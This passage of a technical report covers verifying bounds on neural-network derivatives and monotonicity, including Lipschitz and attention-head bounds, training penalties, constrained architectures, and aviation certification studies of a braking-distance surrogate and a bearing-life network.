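| Intermediate version | 53,000 | 6 minutes |
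| LipSDP, applied to blocks of 10 layers | 32,000 | 27 minutes |
| Most accurate version | 4,800 | 24 minutes |

Even the best bound would allow an input change of 0.02 to move the output by 95, so it couldn't prove that a requirement like R3 holds. The results also vary greatly between networks. For one with 70 layers of 60 neurons, the most accurate version gave a bound of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the network is practically constant in that ball.

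### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, present further difficulties. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention heads compare the tokens by multiplying each pair's numbers together to get a score. Each head then turns its scores into weights with softmax and outputs a weighted average.

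Because the scores are products of inputs, attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded. A head with three one-number tokens x, t and −t shows why. For the first token, the scores are x², xt and −xt, and the output is

y = (x e^(x²) + t e^(xt) − t e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt))

At x = 0 the attention head's derivative is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every t. Many transformers normalise the tokens before each head, which keeps them in a bounded range, but the constant for that range can still be large.

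Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound a head's Jacobian at a given input using its attention weights. They show that the size of the softmax Jacobian is at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. This is 0.5 if two tokens share all the attention equally, 0.02 if one token receives 99% and another the rest, and 0.005 if 196 tokens receive equal shares. A head is therefore most sensitive when it is divided between two tokens. An earlier bound ignored the attention weights and grew with N(N + 1), where N is the number of tokens, a factor of 38,612 for 196 tokens. On a large image transformer called ViT-L, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers.

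Yudin and colleagues evaluated the bound at individual images, where automatic differentiation already gives the exact Jacobian, so their results are of limited use for a safety check. To cover a region, a reviewer would need to find the largest value of the bound over every input in it and then combine the results across heads and layers, which brings back the compounding.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds how far the output of a single attention head in the language model GPT-2 small can move in a chosen direction when the head's normalised input tokens vary within a region. The bound's error shrinks with the square of the region's radius. On every head, the bound was tighter than the one from linear bound propagation, typically 4 to 20 times tighter.

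Ataei attributes much of the looseness of the older methods to bounding one operation at a time. If a list of d numbers can move by a total distance of at most ρ, the squares of the individual changes add up to at most ρ². A method that treats each number separately has to assume that every one of them can move by ρ, so its bound on the sum is dρ². In GPT-2's normalisation layers, this effect overstates one term by a factor of 767. Choosing better straight-line bounds for the individual operations doesn't help, because the error comes from bounding them separately.

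The more accurate method takes much longer. Its median time per head was 22 seconds with 5 tokens, 115 seconds with 9 and 382 seconds with 13. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so running the method on all of them would take about 15 hours for one 13-token prompt and one direction in each head's output. Ataei also proves that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if the token that attends to the others can vary too. Neither Ataei nor Yudin and colleagues bound a complete transformer over a useful region.

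Text adds another problem because words are discrete. Software can differentiate with respect to a word's embedding, but a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. A bound over a small ball around the embedding may therefore cover no other word, and a ball large enough to include a synonym also includes countless points that match no word.

For text it makes more sense to list the allowed substitutions. If each of ten positions has six options, there are about 60 million sentences, too many to run through a large model. For a single head, however, Ataei's method finds the exact worst case. Suppose the attending token is fixed, and token j has the score sⱼ and contributes the value hⱼ to the average. The average exceeds a limit λ exactly when

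e^(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + e^(s₂)(h₂ − λ) + … > 0

Each term depends on only one position, so the software can choose the best option for each position separately. That takes 60 evaluations for each λ instead of 60 million.

### Penalties during training

Developers can train a network to have smaller derivatives by adding a penalty to the loss, commonly the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian. To estimate this sum without computing every row, they can multiply each output by a random sign, add the results and run one backward pass. The squared length of the resulting gradient equals the penalty on average.

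Xu and Sivaranjani compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits, one trained with this penalty and one without. The network trained with the penalty had smaller local Lipschitz bounds and withstood attacks better at every size of disturbance. Training stopped as soon as each network reached 98% accuracy, so their equal accuracy doesn't show whether the penalty lowers the accuracy a network can reach.

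For a sign requirement, the penalty should apply only to violations. For R1, it could be the amount by which ∂y/∂x₁ falls below zero, which is 3 at B and 0 at A and C. This penalty would have no effect on the braking network unless some training points were in the faulty corner. Lowering the bias of neuron 2b would fix the fault at B, but the penalty can't do this, because a tiny change in a bias leaves a ReLU network's derivatives unchanged. The gradient of the penalty therefore affects only the weights.

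Yudin and colleagues penalise the softmax bound instead, which encourages each head either to concentrate on one token or to spread its attention evenly. Han and Kim replace some unstable ReLUs with straight lines and also penalise the neurons that are still unstable. The table shows how much these changes reduce performance on image classification. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

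| Change | Accuracy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty, CIFAR-100 | 91.1% → 88.8% | Correct under attack: 13.1% → 18.9% |
| Milder attention penalty, CIFAR-100 | 91.1% → 91.1% | Correct under attack: 13.1% → 15.5% |
| Straight lines, smaller network, CIFAR-10 | 80.1% → 71.1% | Proved safe: 36.7% → 52.0% |
| Straight lines, 17 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | 89.6% → 68.9% | Proved safe: 0.2% → 51.4% |

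The attention penalty has little downside, but the network still fails on most images under attack. The second method makes proofs possible for about half the images, but lowers accuracy by 9 to 21 percentage points. In the smaller network, it also reduced the local Lipschitz constant from 66 to 16.6. Han and Kim attribute this to replacing the most influential neurons. But replacing the least influential ones instead reduced the constant to 17.5, so most of the reduction must have come from something else, such as the retraining and the extra penalties.

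A penalty only makes good derivatives more likely. The developers still have to check the finished network.

### Limits built into the layers

A more reliable approach is to build the network so that it can't violate the requirement. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, at any depth. Multiplying the output by 5 then guarantees that no input-output derivative exceeds 5, as R3 requires.

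Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, have a constant of exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce them during training. One is the Cayley transform, which takes a matrix B whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal and computes

(I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹

For B = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], the result is the rotation [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]. Training can adjust B freely, and the weight matrix stays orthogonal.

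The guarantee only sets an upper limit, so the derivatives can still vanish. If the ReLUs in each layer remove half of the squared length of a typical change, about a thousandth of its length remains after 20 layers. Activation functions that sort values in small groups avoid this shrinkage, because sorting changes the order of the values but not their size. The limit can also rule out functions that the task needs, such as the steep braking response in section 2.

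Sign requirements have a simpler solution. If all the weights are at least zero and the activation functions never decrease (which rules out SiLU), no path contributes negatively, so the output never falls as an input rises. To make braking decrease with the gap, the engineers can feed in 1 − x₂ instead of x₂. R1 and R2 then hold for every input without further proof.

In a ReLU network, this design also prevents the size bounds from compounding. Without negative weights, no terms cancel, so the derivatives are largest when every neuron is on, and the product of the weight matrices gives their limit. Suppose the braking network used the absolute values of its weights and received 1 − x₂ instead of x₂. The product would be (7, 6), so ∂y/∂x₁ would lie between 0 and 7, and ∂y/∂x₂ between −6 and 0. Multiplying the output weights by 5/6 would then be enough to meet R3. But the network would compute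 a different function, so the engineers would have to train it with these restrictions from the start.

The restriction on the weights is severe, because a ReLU network without negative weights can only compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises. Braking has to level off once the brakes are fully on, and such a network can't reproduce this. Capping the output solves this particular problem and keeps the function monotone. Logistic or tanh neurons can also level off, but they bring back saturation.

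### Checking only the final part

If a large network is unavoidable, the engineers can split the system in two. A deep network could estimate the closing speed and the gap from camera images, and the small braking network could turn these estimates into a command. R1 to R3 then apply to inputs with a physical meaning, and the bounds pass through only a few layers.

The proof covers only the braking network. If the camera network's estimate of the gap is wrong by 0.2, R3 still allows the command to change by 1. The engineers need separate evidence for the size of that error, and accuracy tests can provide it only for images like those in the test set. The division also prevents the braking network from reacting to anything that the two numbers leave out, such as a wet road.

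Cutting a single large network near its end is less useful. Xu and Sivaranjani's method can bound any run of consecutive layers, but the numbers that enter the last few layers usually have no names or units, so nobody knows which way the output should respond to them. It is also hard to choose the region of values that the proof should cover. The region has to include every combination of values that the earlier layers can produce, and proving that it does requires bounding those layers, which the cut was meant to avoid. Alternatively, the software can check during operation that the values lie inside the region, and switch to a simpler controller when they don't.

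## How derivative requirements have been verified in aviation

Two published studies verified monotonicity by comparing outputs instead of computing derivatives, and a reviewer in aviation may have to accept this kind of evidence. In one, researchers from Airbus and Toulouse checked a small network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. In the other, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace worked on a convolutional network that predicts how long a bearing will last.

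### Why braking distance should be monotone

Detailed physical models of braking need too much memory and computing time to run on board an aircraft. Engineers can train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate such a model and replace it on board. If the surrogate overestimates the braking distance, the crew may abandon a landing that would have been safe. If it underestimates the distance, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

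One way to protect against underestimates is to shift every estimate upwards. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, started from networks that underestimated the distance about half the time. With a modified loss and a shift, it was nearly certain that at most 4 in 10,000 estimates would be too low for inputs from the same distribution as the test data. The estimates also became less accurate, with the mean squared error rising from 5.3 to 94.

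A shift doesn't stop the estimate from moving in the wrong direction. If a brake fails and the estimated distance falls, an overrun warning could disappear when the crew needs it. Ducoffe therefore treats monotonicity as a separate safety requirement.

### Brake states have no derivative

*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) argues for checking this requirement formally. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022) describes the same study in detail. The network has 15 inputs, 13 of them discrete, and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLU neurons. Ten of the discrete inputs describe the aircraft's four brakes. Each brake is normal, altered, emergency, burst or released, in order from best to worst. For each of these modes, one input gives the number of brakes in that mode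 and another gives the difference between the left and right sides.

The estimated distance must increase when the brakes deteriorate and everything else stays the same. One brake state is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode.

Suppose one left brake goes from normal to altered. The number of normal brakes falls from 4 to 3, the number of altered brakes rises from 0 to 1, and both left-right differences change too. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one of these four inputs while the others stay fixed, but no possible set of brakes matches that change. A Jacobian-vector product could measure the effect of changing all four together, but it would still include states such as half an altered brake, where a dip in the estimate would do no harm.

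### Bounding the failures from both sides

Vidot's method compares real brake states directly. The two brakes on each side of the aircraft have 15 possible combinations of modes, so the aircraft has 15 × 15 = 225 distinguishable brake states. In 10,800 pairs of these states, one state is worse than the other.

For each pair, a mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network. The first copy receives the better brakes and returns h₁, and the second receives the worse brakes and returns h₂. The other five inputs can take any permitted values but must be the same in both copies. The solver then runs up to two searches:

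1. It looks for values that make h₁ at least h₂ + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. If none exist, the requirement holds for this pair.
2. Otherwise, it looks for values that make h₁ at most h₂. If none exist, the requirement fails for all values. If some exist, it fails only in part.

The pairs that fail for all values give a lower limit on the share of comparisons that break the requirement. Adding the pairs that fail for only some values gives an upper limit. The method then uses the other inputs to divide these partly failing pairs into smaller cells and repeats the searches.

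| Round | Cells in the full partition | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pairs of brake states | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2: other discrete inputs fixed | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3: continuous ranges divided | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4: divided further | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5: divided further | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The analysis took less than 10 hours on an eight-core laptop. It was feasible because the solver skipped every cell that an earlier round had settled. Going by the percentages in the table, the solver examined about 940,000 cells over the five rounds, averaging less than 0.04 seconds each. The gap between the limits halved in each of the last two rounds, as it did for the small braking network when its boxes were halved.

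The method works partly because the mixed-integer program is exact. Interval arithmetic can fail even on much smaller networks. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives a toy runway example with only 12 hidden neurons. The property holds if one output score always exceeds the other, but interval arithmetic puts the difference between −6,171 and 5,000, so it can't show whether the property holds.

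Before accepting Vidot's limits, a reviewer should ask whether any searches timed out, which Vidot doesn't report. In the algorithm as printed, a cell counts as monotone unless the first search finds a violation, so a timeout in that search would count as a proof. A timeout in the second search would count as a failure for all values. The developers should treat any cell whose search timed out as undecided. They should also state the value of ε, which Vidot doesn't give, because the first search ignores violations smaller than ε.

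### What a failure share of 1.5% should mean for approval

The share refers to comparisons between brake states, not to landings. It gives every comparison the same weight, although four normal brakes are far more common than four released ones. At a typical setting of the other inputs, about 160 of the 10,800 comparisons fail. These failures might come from a few badly estimated states or involve most of the 225 states.

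The 0.03% from the first round is small but important, because it corresponds to three pairs of brake states for which the network always gives a shorter distance for the worse brakes, whatever the other inputs are. A reviewer should want to know which three pairs these are.

The share also leaves out the size of each failure, so an estimate that falls by 1 metre counts the same as one that falls by 300 metres. Vidot plans to measure the size of failures in future work. A failure also does not show which of the two estimates is wrong, but comparing both with the reference model would. The crew may abandon a landing unnecessarily if the estimate for the better brakes is too long, or attempt one they should not if the estimate for the worse brakes is too short.

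Vidot argues that a network that fails the requirement in some cells can still be certifiable, because safety is a property of the whole system. The analysis identifies those cells, so the software can switch to a simpler, certified function there. This argument is reasonable, but the requirement compares two brake states, and the software in flight has access only to the current one. Engineers would have to decide in advance which state in each failing pair triggers the switch.

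For this network, a simpler remedy is to have the software run the network for the current brake state and every better one, then use the largest estimate. The result never falls as the brakes deteriorate, and it is never lower than the network's own estimate. This takes at most 225 runs, or about 300,000 multiplications. However, some estimates become longer, so the crew may abandon more landings.

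A small share of failures therefore does not necessarily rule out approval, but the reviewer also needs to know where the failures occur and how large they are in metres, and to see a tested way of handling them.

### The bearing-life network

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance, its 2023 project with Collins Aerospace. The project's test case is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so a wrong estimate has less immediate consequences than a wrong braking distance.

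The team checked stability and monotonicity, among other properties. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes stability in terms of whether small disturbances around the training points can cause large changes in the output. R3 is similar but covers a whole region. Monotonicity here concerns how a wear indicator changes over a time window.

A single input-output derivative describes a jump in one reading while the other readings stay the same, so it is a poor match for such a trend. A steady rise over five readings corresponds to the direction v = (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), so the relevant derivative would be the Jacobian-vector product for v.

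*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* replaces the global properties with local ones at the points of a test dataset, which makes the problem easier for existing tools. The paper gives no evidence for the step from local to global properties and no bounds on the error this step introduces, leaving both to future work. Until both are available, a reviewer should accept the results only as local.

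Comparing each estimate only with the one at a fixed test point can also miss a fault. Suppose the estimated life is 100 hours at the test point, 70 hours for a slightly steeper wear trend and 90 hours for a much steeper one. Both estimates are correctly below 100, but the much steeper trend should not give a longer life than the slightly steeper one.

The study combines abstract interpretation, which computes sound bounds on the outputs, with simulations that search for counterexamples. The reviewer should ask for separate counts of proved, refuted and undecided cases, because a single success rate could hide the undecided ones.

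The paper concludes from its numerical results that the approach can be applied to this network. EASA still lists the tools' scalability as a challenge that needs further work, particularly for models with many inputs. The time a proof takes doesn't depend only on the network's size. In Ducoffe's 2022 figures for a collision-avoidance network, a fast but incomplete method proved local robustness in 74% of 304,000 boxes in 15 minutes, whereas a complete method took 198 hours. With adversarial training, the fast method proved 70% in 7 minutes and the complete method took 4 hours and 20 minutes.

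Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the trained bearing networks and their properties so that others could test verification tools on them. The task was also part of the 2022 verification competition, which capped the combined time limits for all instances in a benchmark at 6 hours (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). For a benchmark with 100 instances, that is an average of 3.6 minutes each. An instance left unsolved in such a competition may only need more time, which a certification project could allow.

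### Comparing outputs or computing derivatives

Comparing outputs is better for the brake states because it tests the requirement as the engineers wrote it and needs no values between the real states. It also fits VNN-LIB, the standard query language in which Kirov and Rollini supply their properties.

A full comparison has the disadvantage of needing two copies of the network. The braking-distance network would need 118 on-off variables instead of 59. A derivative program needs only one copy, although it has to handle products of these variables. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* describes exact solutions as impractical with around 1,000 such variables, and a second copy could bring a network with several hundred neurons to that size. If the solver runs out of time, it can still return a lower limit on the derivative, which may be enough for a proof.

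Derivatives are better for continuous inputs such as the landing speed because they avoid comparing pairs of values. Vidot considers the two approaches complementary and suggests using derivatives to extend the analysis to continuous inputs. The published limits of 1.39% and 1.61% cover only the brake states, not speed or weight.

### Where this evidence fits in the rules

Conventional aviation software must meet its requirements, and its developers must show that their tests exercise the code and that each part of the code traces back to a requirement. Cofer explains that this doesn't work for neural networks because a few tests can exercise every line of a network's code without revealing unintended behaviour, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. EASA calls the process meant to fill this gap "learning assurance".

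EASA first set out its objectives in the concept paper *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, and a second issue extended them to Level 2. Vidot presents the braking study as a partial answer to one objective, LM-10, which calls for verifying the trained model against its requirements. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* acknowledges that practical ways of meeting the objectives need further research. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

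The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. In 2023, when the committee was still drafting it under the number AS6983, Cofer outlined a process with four stages:

1. Define the operating domain, collect representative data and train the model.
2. Verify the trained model, including its stability, its robustness and its behaviour between training points.
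3. Implement the model with traditional software methods.
4. Show that the implementation preserves the model's properties on the target hardware.

Derivative bounds and output comparisons belong in the second stage. The fourth stage matters just as much, because a proof about the trained model may not hold for a rounded or quantised copy. Ducoffe warned in 2022 that verification tools did not guarantee that a property would still hold after rounding or quantisation.

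The table separates the expectations in this guidance from the proposals in the studies.

| Question | Guidance | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model meet its stated requirements? | Yes, under EASA's objectives | Vidot offers a method for one type of requirement |
| Must monotonicity be one of them? | It depends on the function and its safety requirements | Ducoffe and colleagues expect that its formal verification may become mandatory |
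| Must the evidence be a formal proof? | EASA prescribes no particular tool or method | ForMuLA shows how proofs could support EASA's objectives |
| Can some inputs fail? | The system must still be safe | Vidot would accept failures that the system detects and handles |

In *Robustness Verification*, a talk that refers to ARP6983, Ducoffe (2024) also lists monotonicity in selected inputs as a property for surrogate models. This applies the standard to one kind of model and doesn't make monotonicity compulsory for every network.

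Cofer suggests two kinds of network as the first candidates for approval. One is a network whose failure would have only minor effects, which developers could test largely as a black box. The other is a simple network with a few well-defined numerical inputs. It could serve even the most critical functions if its developers completed the full learning assurance process. They would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer's list of suitable techniques includes using gradients to bound the output between data points, an idea that Zakrzewski applied to fuel gauging.

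The braking-distance network is close to the second kind, with 15 numerical inputs and about 1,400 weights and biases. The bearing network is closer to the first because its estimates are used on the ground. Cofer expects that complex networks, such as those that process images, cannot yet meet the objectives for critical functions.
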